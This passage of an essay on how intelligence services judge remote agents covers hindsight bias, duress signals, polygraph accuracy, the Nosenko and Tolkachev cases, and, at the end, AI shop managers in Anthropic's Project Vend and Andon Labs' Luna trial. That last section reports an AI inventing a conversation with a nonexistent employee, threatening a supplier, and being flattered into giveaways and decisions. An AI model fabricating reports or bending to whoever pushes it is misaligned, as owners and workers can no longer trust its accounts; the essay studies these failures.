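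Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. When he asked how likely each result had been beforehand, students gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told. The ending they were told also affected which details they considered important.

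An inquiry can make the same mistake by looking only at the agents who turned out to be false. Suppose a service has 100 agents, ten of them under enemy control, and the desk receives warnings about eight of those ten and 27 of the 90 genuine ones. Only 23% of the 35 agents who drew warnings are controlled. An inquiry into the ten failures alone would find that the service ignored warnings in eight of them, which would look damning because it leaves out the 27 genuine agents. Orleans similarly points out that some of the signs that should have worried the CIA about Zhomov also appear with genuine agents.

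A rational handler could therefore have believed some of these agents. In the earlier example of five agents reporting an army in Kent, a German analyst who allowed for the possibility of a single British controller should still have been 80% sure that the nonexistent army was real. Officers whose confidence did not fall when the evidence turned against them, such as the CIA analysts who saw the wall at Djerf al Nadaf, are harder to defend.

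## How can a remote source be tested, and how do controlled agents pass?

A handler who distrusts his own impressions needs another way to judge his agent. Paul Redmond, the former CIA counterintelligence chief, wrote that a Western service has little to go on when the agent lives in a denied area. From Redmond's advice, Orleans draws four grounds for judging an agent: word from a spy inside the opposing service, the value of the agent's information, confirmation by other sources, and the history of the case, especially how it began. An opponent can defeat all four, but usually has to sacrifice something to do it. The more he would have to sacrifice, the more a good result should reassure the handler.

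### Redmond's four grounds

A spy inside the opposing service may know who directs the agent. Codebreakers can sometimes find out too, as the British did with the Abwehr. The usual defence is to tell very few colleagues. Valentin Klimenko, who ran the KGB's false volunteer Zhomov, reportedly gave him the assignment in private, away from KGB property. Zhomov's former colleague Papushin seems not to have known. Ames did not know either, so in 1990 he kept warning the KGB about a supposed traitor whom the KGB itself had sent to the CIA. Ames's handler apparently had to reassure him that Zhomov would not give him away.

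The opponent can also plant the inside spy. A KGB officer who only pretends to spy for the other side can vouch for false agents and denounce real ones, so a service that believes him needs someone else to vouch for him. Zhomov was one such officer, and the KGB reduced the risk that he would really defect by keeping him in Moscow, where it could watch him.

Valuable information is evidence that an agent is genuine only if the other side would be unwilling to give it away. KGB officers were reluctant to release real secrets because a superior might later decide they had given away too much. Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would approve the release of even a worthless document, for fear of being shot for treason. KGB dangles therefore tended to claim that they rarely saw important material. Zhomov made the same excuse, although his job should have given him plenty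 to report.

That excuse lets a handler compare what the agent delivers with what a man in his job should be able to get. Begoum warned officers who run doubles not to make the other side want more than they could later supply without giving away too much. A suspicious handler can exploit this difficulty by asking for a little more each time. A genuine agent will also reach a limit, but it should fit his job and the danger he is in, whereas a controlled agent's limit depends on what his masters are willing to lose.

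Other sources can confirm a report only if the opponent doesn't control them too, and Redmond noted that in a denied area there may be few other sources. Between March and October 1986, a man who claimed to be a KGB officer sent six anonymous letters to a CIA officer in Bonn. He wrote that the KGB had exposed a recently lost agent by technical means, through the CIA's Moscow station. The CIA later concluded that he was an invention. Zhomov blamed surveillance instead. Neither story involved a traitor in the CIA, but a handler who checked only whether the two explanations agreed would have missed that similarity.

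The opponent needs more staff and planning for each extra false source, because he has to keep their stories consistent. Faking physical evidence can take much more work. He has to build something to fool a camera in an aircraft, whereas two agents can report an imaginary division in two messages.

The history of a case shows which side made the first approach. According to Orleans, the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have been suspicious of a volunteer who, like Zhomov, offered to spy at once and arrived with a complete plan for keeping in touch. An opponent can avoid this warning sign with a stake-out, in which he waits for the foreign service to approach people he has already recruited, but that may take years or never happen. An agent who was genuine when he volunteered may also have been captured since, so Begoum told officers to test agents continuously and to reread the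 whole file from time to time.

### Tests of who is sending

A service can also set its own tests, commonly a duress signal, a personal question or a check of the operator's touch on the Morse key. These can expose a stranger at the radio or a prisoner who resists. A willing double or a fabricator passes all three, because he really is the man his handler knows and nobody is forcing him.

SOE's security check was a deliberate mistake that an agent left out if he was captured, but carelessness or a bad signal could also explain its absence. A word that an agent is meant to send only when captured is much harder to explain away. Suppose that a free agent uses the word by accident in one message in a thousand, that a captured one manages to send it 30% of the time, and that the handler starts with a 10% estimate of control. If the word arrives, the estimate should rise to about 97%. If it doesn't,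 the estimate should fall only to about 7%, because most captured agents would not have sent it either. Handlers should therefore act on a duress signal, but treat its absence as only weak evidence that the agent is free.

Personal questions fail when the captors can ask the prisoner for the answers, as they did with Noor Inayat Khan and the officers in Scherhorn's camp. A better test is a question to which the agent and the handler agreed on a false answer before the agent left. Captors who check the facts will send the true answer and give themselves away. But this test also fails if the prisoner reveals the arrangement, whether because he has been broken or because he is willing to cooperate.

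An operator's touch on the key, or "fist", can reveal a capture only if the captors replace him. A free man's rhythm may also change if he is cold, frightened or using a new key, so an odd message should prompt more tests. If the captors know that his fist has been recorded, they have a reason to keep him at the radio, where he can try to send a warning, as Lauwers did. A recording and a duress signal therefore work better together than either alone, provided that someone in London is looking for the warning.

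### Tests that cost the opponent something

A handler can catch a liar by asking questions he already knows the answers to, but a controlled agent passes whenever his controllers let him answer truthfully. The best question is one they would want answered falsely, on a subject where they don't realise the handler knows the truth. Orleans thinks the KGB may have tested Ames this way without asking him anything. The KGB knew everything about Zhomov, though Ames didn't realise this, so it could check Ames's reports on him against the facts. If Ames had left out or altered anything, the KGB would have had reason to doubt him.

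Tasks with visible results are harder to fake than answers, but the handler has to see the result for himself, which London could not do at Kootwijk. Even a real result doesn't prove the agent is loyal, because the enemy may have accepted the loss to make him credible, as al-Qaeda apparently did with Balawi. Before setting a task, a handler should estimate how much the enemy would sacrifice to have this agent believed, and choose a task that would require a greater sacrifice.

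Begoum described another method, in which a service passes information through a double to provoke the other side, then watches for a reaction through a separate operation. A handler could use this method on an agent he doubts by telling only him about a false hiding place. If police turn up to watch it, the agent has probably told them or is under their control, although they may have followed him there. If nobody comes, the handler has learned less, because a patient service would stay away. He also needs a way to watch the place without exposing anyone.

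Meeting the agent in person rules out an imposter at the radio and allows long questioning if there is time, but in Moscow, CIA officers could meet a source for only about four to seven minutes. An agent's manner is weak evidence in any case. *Lie Detection*, a review of the research, concludes that people detect lies better by systematically analysing what someone says than by watching his behaviour, but are still far from reliable. The reviewers see some promise in interviews where independent evidence exists. Before a meeting, a handler should therefore collect facts that the agent doesn't know the handler has. The handler should also choose the place, since Boryczka met only the people the security ministry wanted him to meet on his trip to Poland.

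An offer of escape, like the one that exposed Zhomov, is usually the strongest of these tests. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 60% of genuine agents would accept the offer and complete the journey, but only 2% of controlled ones would. A handler who started with a 50% estimate that his agent was controlled should lower it to about 3% if the agent arrives. If the agent doesn't arrive, the estimate should rise to only about 71%, since a genuine agent may lose his nerve or refuse to leave his parents. A genuine agent who escapes can no longer spy, so a service tends to put off the test until the case is nearly over.

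### What a polygraph can add

Begoum advised giving a double agent a polygraph test early and repeating it later. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017) reports a 1951 proposal to use the test to validate CIA agents. It also credits CIA examiners with uncovering a large double-agent operation during the Korean War, when the South Koreans were sending teams into the North. But we can't tell from one success how often the test is wrong.

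The main scientific review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It used 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes, and measured accuracy on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 for seven sets from real investigations. The index is not the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on where the examiner sets the pass mark and how many of the people tested are lying.

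When about 10% of truthful people failed the polygraph, it caught between 43% and 100% of the liars, depending on the study. The National Research Council thought these studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice. The laboratory volunteers had no training in beating the test and little to lose by failing. In the studies of real investigations, examiners often knew some of the evidence before they began.

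The committee then considered screening, where there is no particular crime to ask about. It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an index of 0.90, which was better than it expected in reality. The results depend on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

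The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. In October 2006 the Department of Energy, whose laboratories the committee had examined, began requiring a specific reason to test anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

Among agents, by contrast, far more than one in a thousand may be false. The strict pass mark would be useful to a handler who put the chance of control at 10%, because he should raise it to about 36% if the agent fails and lower it to about 3% if the agent passes. But if 86% of the agents in a country are doubles, as in the earlier example of a service whose genuine agents the police keep arresting, an agent who passes still has about a 59% chance of being a double.

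These calculations also assume that the double is untrained. People can deliberately change every response the machine records, and the National Research Council found enough research to worry that they can learn to do so successfully. A hostile service has the motive and the means to train its doubles. If training allowed them to pass as often as honest agents, passing would not be evidence of honesty.

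There is less public evidence about the polygraph in Cuban cases than its reputation there suggests. Nicolás Sirgado, a Cuban Interior Ministry officer who posed as a CIA agent, reportedly passed three CIA polygraph tests. The case of Ana Montes, an American analyst at the DIA who spied for Cuba, is better documented. She passed a polygraph test in 1994, after about a decade of spying. Cuban officers had reportedly taught her to tense certain muscles, but nobody knows whether that helped. The Miami Herald described her as one of several American traitors who had beaten the test, and noted that prosecutors still planned to use a polygraph to check her confession.

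A few passes do not prove that the Cubans had a special technique. If the CIA had tested four dozen untrained doubles once each, and the test missed one in five, nine or ten would have passed. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because an agent who passes once through calm or practice may pass again for the same reason.

Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, published about fifteen years after the Council's report, argues that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the report's conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) were more favourable in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, which combined 138 sets of results and found a strong association between the test's verdicts and the truth, with an effect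 size of 0.69. They also admitted that the field research had limits and that problems within the profession lower accuracy in practice. One of the three worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests. Studies of ordinary examinees can't show a handler how well the test works on people whom a hostile service has prepared.

Some liars confess when faced with a polygraph, and a confession can be more useful than the chart. But the Council found no evidence that they confess more readily when tested on a real polygraph than on an inert box they believe is one. It worried more about overconfidence, because officials who trust the test may relax other precautions. A handler who treats a pass as proof may therefore be worse off than one who has no polygraph.

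### Who should judge the results, and what happens when a source fails?

Handlers interpret most of these tests, and they have reasons to want the agent to pass. A separate validator has less to lose if the agent fails. He can ask questions that might offend the agent, and he may have seen the same excuse in other files. But he is independent only if he can read the original messages and order new tests. If he works from the handler's summary, he will probably repeat the handler's mistakes.

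The FBI lacked such a check on James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster who committed crimes including murder while he was an informant. Although Bulger was not a foreign double agent, his handler had become too close to him to judge him, and headquarters had failed to oversee them both. The handler later warned Bulger, who fled before he could be prosecuted.

A service that decides a source is false also has to deal with everything he has already reported. A warning notice is not enough, as the case of the Iraqi major showed. Suppose 20 analysts have used his reports, and each has a 90% chance of seeing the warning and remembering it at the right moment. The chance that at least one of them uses a bad report again is about 88%.

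A proper recall would attach the warning to the reports themselves, so that nobody has to remember it. This requires every report to have a permanent source number that stays with the claim when an analyst copies it into another paper. The service also needs a list of who received the reports, and someone has to reconsider the conclusions that depended on them. All of this can be done without telling readers the source's name.

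### What changed after 2005, and did it work?

The Attorney General revised the rules for FBI informants in December 2006. An informant whom the FBI had used for more than five consecutive years needed an enhanced review every five years, and a joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department had to approve keeping him. The FBI issued a manual on validation in 2007. In January 2008 a directive from the CIA's director, who oversees human intelligence for the whole government, set common validation standards for all the American services that collect it. Even so, the CIA did not formally check Balawi in 2009.

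The best public evidence about the FBI's system is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019). By the FBI's count, nearly half of its long-term sources were awaiting validation in May 2019. The auditors could not verify the figure because the FBI's computer system did not reliably identify long-term sources and staff had to compile the list by hand.

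One cause was a lack of staff. FBI headquarters had 213 people working on validation in February 2010 and 29 in March 2019. Officials had cut the posts because they expected budget reductions in 2013, and when the reductions did not arrive as expected, they gave the posts to the field offices. For more than a year from July 2017, one person was responsible for validating every long-term source. She trained her successor, though she told the auditors that her own training had been inadequate. He said he was only checking that the field offices had completed their annual reports, so the independent review consisted largely of reading reports from the informants' own offices.

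The reviews were also shallow. Reviewers examined only one year of a source's file in depth, even if he had worked for the FBI for ten. They covered what he had contributed but did not corroborate it. The guidance discouraged them from drawing conclusions or making recommendations, although the committee that decided whether to keep a source depended on their reports. One committee member told the auditors that this left the committee in a "terrible decision-making position".

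FBI officials answered that long service was a poor indicator of risk. They had developed a scoring system to direct their limited staff to the most dangerous sources, and in 2015 they removed length of service from it. Scoring is a reasonable way to use a small staff if the scores are good, but a well-run double may show few of the signs that raise a score. A fixed five-year review would at least reach a source whom nobody suspects. The auditors objected mainly that officials had abandoned the rule without asking the Justice Department to change it. They also wanted strong evidence that long-term sources were no longer a risk before the FBI dropped length of service as a factor.

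By early 2019 the FBI planned to return the work to a unit with 18 analysts, each of whom would complete two long-term reviews every three months, for a total of 144 a year. The auditors did not believe this rate would significantly reduce the backlog, the size of which is redacted in the public version of the audit.

The audit is limited evidence about remote agents because FBI officers can usually meet their informants and check them against American records, which should make validation easier than it was in Moscow or Baghdad. The auditors also examined whether the FBI carried out its reviews, not whether the reviews caught false sources. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many false sources the new rules exposed and how many genuine ones they wrongly rejected, and no American service appears to have published either number.

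## What does too much suspicion cost?

A service would have trouble counting the genuine sources it has rejected. A defector may expose a false agent, but a genuine volunteer whom the service turns away usually goes home and stays in its files as a probable provocation. The CIA rejected so many Soviet volunteers in the 1960s that its officers later tried to work out what the agency had lost.

### Angleton's theory

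James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff until 1974. According to Orleans, he believed from the early 1960s that the KGB was nearly all-powerful, that it had a highly placed agent in the CIA, and that Soviet volunteers and defectors were probably all provocations. He also thought the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was a KGB deception.

He relied heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB major who defected in December 1961 and warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Anyone who believed this warning had a reason to distrust every later defector who contradicted Golitsyn.

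Colleagues called the theory the "Monster Plot", and in 1976 the CIA asked John Hart, a retired officer, to review the damage. One part of his report, *Impact of the "Monster Plot" on CIA's Positive Intelligence and CI Missions* (CIA, 2019), quotes a colleague's list of the setbacks that had made David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, receptive to Angleton. Murphy had seen one operation after another fail in Germany, and the KGB had agents in both the West German and British services there. He had good reason to wonder what else the KGB knew, but those two agents could explain many of the losses without a traitor in the CIA.

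Angleton preferred talking to writing, and his staff never produced a complete, documented report on the threat, so few people could check his claims. After he left, colleagues examined his staff's files and found no support for his central claims about the KGB's influence on world affairs.

### Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the KGB's internal counterintelligence arm, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and offered to sell it information. Tennent Bagley, who met him there, believed him at first but changed his mind at headquarters after reading what Golitsyn had said.

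Nosenko came back to Geneva in January 1964 and defected soon afterwards. He now said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union and killed President Kennedy two months earlier. He said the KGB had thought Oswald unstable and never used him. Moscow would have wanted Washington to believe this whether or not it was true, so the claim was poor evidence either way.

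Other doubts about Nosenko were more specific. He claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain. He said Moscow had sent a telegram recalling him, and later admitted he had invented the telegram. Another objection, in a CIA memorandum of March 1964, was that he knew too little about Soviet policy for a man of his background. An internal critic later replied that this objection was wrong, and that nobody had asked the three people in the clandestine service who were qualified to judge.

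In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up and kept him in isolation for more than three years, much of the time in a windowless concrete cell built for him in Virginia. His interrogators wanted a confession but never got one. Hart's CIA review found that the case against him had involved mistranslation, selective omission of data and deliberate misuse of the polygraph. The confinement could not have shown whether he was a genuine defector. A genuine defector would have had no plot to confess, and after months alone he might have contradicted himself from exhaustion rather than because he was lying.

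Richard Helms, the CIA's director, eventually ordered a new investigation. The agency cleared Nosenko in 1968 and later employed him as a consultant. Hart's team of five, which worked for about six months, agreed that he had been genuine from the beginning and called the doubts "of our own making".

### Five ways to judge him

By 1975, Richards Heuer feared that the position he had taken in this dispute would block his advancement in operations, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the CIA's journal. In a 1987 article, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, he compared how his colleagues had tried to decide whether Nosenko was deceiving them.

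One way to judge whether Nosenko was a false defector was to look for a motive. The KGB might have sent him to hide a connection with Oswald or to protect a spy in the CIA. But a hostile service nearly always has some reason to plant a false defector, so a motive is weak evidence that any particular defector is false.

Bagley concentrated on contradictions, and the case against Nosenko grew into a paper of about a thousand pages. The number of contradictions depends partly on how many statements the investigators check. If an honest defector gets 2% of his details wrong and investigators check 2,000, they will find about 40 errors. They need to know whether a genuine defector would have made fewer errors than the man they are judging. The CIA had no written criteria for judging defectors and had not collated its data on earlier ones, so it had little to compare Nosenko with.

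Another method was to compare Nosenko's account with that of Golitsyn, a source the CIA already trusted. This works only if the trusted source is right, because every honest defector who corrects his errors will fail the test.

Nosenko's defenders judged him by how much he had harmed the KGB. He had pointed the Americans to hidden microphones in their Moscow embassy and given leads to two Soviet spies, the British Admiralty clerk John Vassall and the American sergeant Robert Johnson. Doubters replied that Golitsyn's defection had already endangered some of these secrets, so the KGB might have lost little by giving them away. To judge Nosenko this way, the CIA had to know which secrets the KGB thought it had already lost.

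The remaining method was to predict what should happen if the theory was true. A plot large enough to include Nosenko and a senior traitor should have left traces that later defectors or investigations would find. This is the best of the five methods because events can prove the theory wrong, but it can take years, and Nosenko was imprisoned for the first few. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

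Bagley never accepted this. In *Spy Wars* (Bagley, 2007), he argues that the CIA hid the truth about Nosenko, drawing on conversations with KGB veterans he sought out after the Cold War. He knew the case as well as anyone, but he also had a reputation to defend, since Hart had called his handling of it incompetent in his report. In 1979, a House committee on the Kennedy assassination said it was certain that Nosenko had lied about Oswald at some point, though it could not resolve the case. It also thought the CIA's treatment of Nosenko had virtually ruined him as a source on the assassination.

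Hart called the chance of the KGB sending such a man "negligible" because there was no record of the Soviet Union successfully planting one of its intelligence officers in a major Western government. That overstated his case, since a successful plant would leave no such record. He had better reason to doubt that the scheme was practical, because a false defector has to live among his enemies for years without supervision. The KGB later used Zhomov against the CIA, partly by exploiting the agency's assumptions, but he stayed in Moscow.

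Nosenko's lies about his rank and the telegram are good reasons to doubt his other claims, but a genuine defector might also exaggerate his importance to get a better reception. To show that he was a plant, Bagley's side still needs to prove that he was sent to protect a traitor or a secret.

### When confirmation counts against a source

Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two friends of his, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Both were well-connected Soviet diplomats who drank too much and had marital problems. The CIA had independent information that they might be open to recruitment.

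Reports about Suslov from other sources would normally have supported Nosenko's tip. But in July 1964 the CIA's Soviet division wrote that they strengthened its suspicion that the KGB was offering Suslov. If nobody else had mentioned him, the division could have said that the tip lacked confirmation. In his review for the CIA, Hart argues that the theory of a KGB plot left the agency with no independent sources, since any source might be part of the plot.

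Murphy was less rigid than Bagley and kept pushing for new cases, and officers made some attempts to approach the two diplomats. When Bagley and a colleague proposed taking whatever Vakhrushev offered and sorting the good from the bad, Helms pointed out a practical problem: they had already spent months doing this with Nosenko.

In October 1968 the CIA's inspector general criticised the division for excessive pessimism and preoccupation with Nosenko. Hart thought the theory had set back operations against the Soviets by years, though he said nobody knows how many more agents and defectors the United States might otherwise have gained. However, he didn't have time to go through most of the files, and according to the opening pages of his CIA report, it hardly covered the FBI's part in the affair.

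The CIA stood to lose a lot by distrusting volunteers. Hart found that almost all its human sources of strategic intelligence in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, approached several Western travellers before anyone put him in touch with the British and American services. His information helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis, yet Angleton claimed he was spreading disinformation.

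Burton Gerber's 1971 review found that most of the volunteers Angleton's staff had condemned were probably genuine. The review is known publicly only through later accounts, and Gerber could not go back and run the people the CIA had refused. Orleans still accepts his conclusion and reports that it became influential after Angleton left, when the division grew more willing to work with Soviet volunteers.

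The reaction went too far in some ways. Martin, reviewing Robert Baer's book *The Fourth Man*, writes that Angleton was sure the KGB had agents in the CIA, and that his successors were just as sure it had none. Angleton's false alarms had made real warnings easier to dismiss, and his successors were slow to notice that Edward Lee Howard and Aldrich Ames were selling secrets.

### An engineer at a petrol station

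More than two years after Angleton's departure, CIA headquarters still turned away Adolf Tolkachev when he approached the agency in Moscow. Royden (2003) recounts the case from the agency's files in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*. In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to the CIA's station chief, who was waiting for petrol, and asked whether he was American. He then dropped a note onto the station chief's car seat requesting a confidential meeting.

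Headquarters refused. The note did not identify its writer or explain what he knew, and the KGB often used false volunteers to expose CIA officers. The station had other operations planned, and the new secretary of state was about to visit Moscow.

Tolkachev returned twice in February. He wrote that he was an engineer and understood the fear of a provocation, but was afraid to put his name on paper. The station chief wanted to reply, but headquarters forbade it. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him. In December Tolkachev gave a letter to another American at a market, this time with two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft.

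Gardner Hathaway, the new station chief, urged a reply. Headquarters wavered, then refused again in January 1978. It had recently lost officers from Moscow and was unwilling to risk losing another. It also judged that the two pages would not do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union.

The test was sensible in principle, but it required Tolkachev to give his most dangerous secrets to strangers who had not yet agreed to speak to him. Each approach also gave the police another chance to catch him.

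In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics. Tolkachev then passed another note, with all but two digits of his telephone number. He stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each with one of the missing digits, while Hathaway's wife drove past. Headquarters agreed to contact him, but Tolkachev's wife answered the first call and the second also failed. On 1 March he made his seventh approach, with 11 handwritten pages and his full name, and wrote that he would give up if this failed.

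John Guilsher, a CIA officer, reached Tolkachev by telephone four days later. Tolkachev supplied secrets for more than six years, until his arrest in 1985. American military analysts said his early reports alone had saved them up to five years of research and development. Royden blames Howard for betraying him. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

The agent's early reports matched what the Americans already knew from photographs and intercepted communications, and the military recipients thought the new material would be very damaging to Moscow. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that he was genuine. Benjamin Fischer, the former CIA historian, has published a sceptical view of the case. If the agent had been less persistent, he would have stopped after the second or third refusal, and the CIA might still have him on file as a suspected provocation.

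### The price of each mistake

A test that screens out enemy-controlled volunteers can also reject genuine ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people volunteer and 20 of them are under enemy control. The test catches 80% of the controlled volunteers but wrongly flags 15% of the genuine ones, so the service rejects 16 controlled volunteers and 12 genuine ones. Of the 72 people who pass, four are under enemy control, or just under 6%.

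If 90 of the 100 are under enemy control, the same test lets through 18 false volunteers and eight or nine genuine ones. About two-thirds of the people the service accepts are then working for the enemy. The service could also ignore the test and accept or refuse everyone:

| Policy | If 20 are controlled | If 90 are controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 20 false accepted | 90 false accepted |
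| Use the test | 4 false accepted, 12 genuine refused | 18 false accepted, 1 or 2 genuine refused |
| Refuse everyone | 80 genuine refused | 10 genuine refused |

If both mistakes do equal harm, the service should use the test when 20 volunteers are under enemy control and refuse everyone when 90 are. Angleton's policy would therefore have made sense if he had been right about how common provocations were. But if losing a genuine source does ten times as much harm as accepting a false one, the service should accept everyone when 20 are under enemy control and use the test when 90 are.

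For a single volunteer, the rule is to accept him if:

*odds that he is controlled < cost of refusing a genuine source ÷ cost of accepting a false one*

If rejecting a genuine volunteer is ten times as bad as accepting a false one, a service should accept a volunteer even if it thinks there is a 90% chance that he is false. That ratio depends on what the service plans to do. Answering Tolkachev's note risked an officer's expulsion, while letting Balawi into the base at Khost without a search risked the lives of everyone near him.

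A handler can estimate these costs, but he seldom knows how many volunteers are under enemy control. The CIA seems to have overestimated the number among Soviet volunteers in the 1960s and underestimated it among Cuban agents in the following decades. A service's own records can lead it to overestimate. In the example with 20 controlled volunteers, the test flags 28 people, and 12 of those are genuine. If the service never rechecks the people it flags, it will count those 12 as provocations too, and may make its test stricter.

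Gerber's review was valuable because he went back to the people the CIA had rejected. He found that most were probably genuine, which suggests that Angleton's methods were worse than the invented test. With that test, most of the rejected volunteers would be genuine only if fewer than about 16 in 100 of all volunteers were under enemy control.

A service can also limit the damage from a mistake by committing gradually. After the first call to Tolkachev, the CIA waited until August to leave him a dirty work mitten containing instructions, secret-writing materials and a code pad. He sent back three letters with useful intelligence, and Guilsher met him for the first time on New Year's Day 1979. If Tolkachev had been a dangle, the KGB would have gained the mitten's contents and a chance to catch the person who left it.

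## Would an AI that directs people remotely be fooled in the same ways?

The handlers described so far were individuals or offices staffed by people. Since 2025 researchers have also put AI systems in charge of workers, with messages as the systems' main source of information about them. These systems run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text. A model can write replies and, when connected to other software, place orders, hire staff and pay them.

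In small, lawful trials, companies already let an AI manage work that it can't observe. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and owners did not intend, might also recruit people to act for it. This second situation is still hypothetical, so we have to infer most of what we say about it from the lawful trials and the record of human handlers.

### The office shop

Early in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the trial, describes a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It had to ask people at Andon Labs to do physical work, such as restocking or inspecting the machine.

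Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, and many set out to trick it. They talked it into issuing discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned giving a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree.

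Claudius also had no independent source of information about its supplies. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the AI, also played the wholesalers. One company therefore controlled both sets of messages, much as MI5 was behind all of Garbo's subagents. Claudius discovered that some of its supposed e-mail went through Slack, an office chat service, but Anthropic does not report that it learned who the wholesalers were.

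An AI can also be the fabricator. On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. When a human handler passes on a strange report, headquarters can usually assume that somebody sent it to him, but the owner of an AI manager also has to check whether the AI made it up.

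In a second phase, the partners gave Claudius newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools for research and record-keeping. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, says weeks with losses largely disappeared, but false claims still fooled Claudius. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI "chief executive", one employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for his choice, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

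Another employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. Claudius offered to message the thieves, although it didn't know who they were, and then tried to hire the employee as a security officer. This is close to the best response a fabricator could hope for after reporting a threat that only he had seen.

These were jokes and deliberate tests by people who knew they were dealing with an AI. Anthropic describes individual incidents and does not count the false claims that Claudius rejected, so we can't work out how often such claims succeed. The incidents do show that better models improved the business without making Claudius much harder to deceive.

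### A warning in the AI's own files

In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs gave another AI, Luna, $100,000 and a real shop in San Francisco. Luna hired the staff and supervised them through security cameras, email and phone. In August the company announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in *The Decoder*, names Claude Opus 4.8.

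The employee does not seem to have deceived anyone, but the case is useful because the manager failed to act on a plain warning sign. According to TechFeed, Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. It required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna formally recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals.

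Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its files for the rules. Luna found them but suggested only another warning. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, relaying a report in *Time*, says that an Andon Labs staff member then asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that the question was leading. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. It is hard to tell how much the evidence persuaded Luna and how much Luna was agreeing with its supervisor, as it had earlier agreed with the employee. Andon Labs, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), called the dismissal "a single event" and acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act.

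The company replayed the decision three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The more capable models were generally more consistent. In another test, GPT-4o, an older model that critics had faulted for agreeing too readily with users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs.

Hiring the replacement was closer to a handler's problem, because Luna had to judge a stranger from what the applicant supplied. Among several reasons for doubt, the applicant had changed jobs often, but Luna took this as a sign of broad experience. All 21 replays across the seven models favoured hiring. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs switched to checking references first. Luna could not reach any referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of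 the 21 replays.

Luna asked for evidence about the applicant, received none, and came to the same conclusion as before, almost as if it had never asked. Suppose, with invented figures, that one applicant in five is unsuitable, and that no referee can be reached for 10% of suitable applicants and 50% of unsuitable ones. Failing to reach anyone should then raise the chance that this applicant is unsuitable from 20% to about 56%. The applicant may still have been honest.

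Andon Labs then required one confirmed reference before hiring, and the applicant did not get the job. Similarly, one of the most useful changes Anthropic had made in its own shop was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying. A fixed rule works even when the manager is inclined to trust the person it is dealing with, which is also why the officers at Khost needed a rule about searches.

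### Can a language model recognise a lie?

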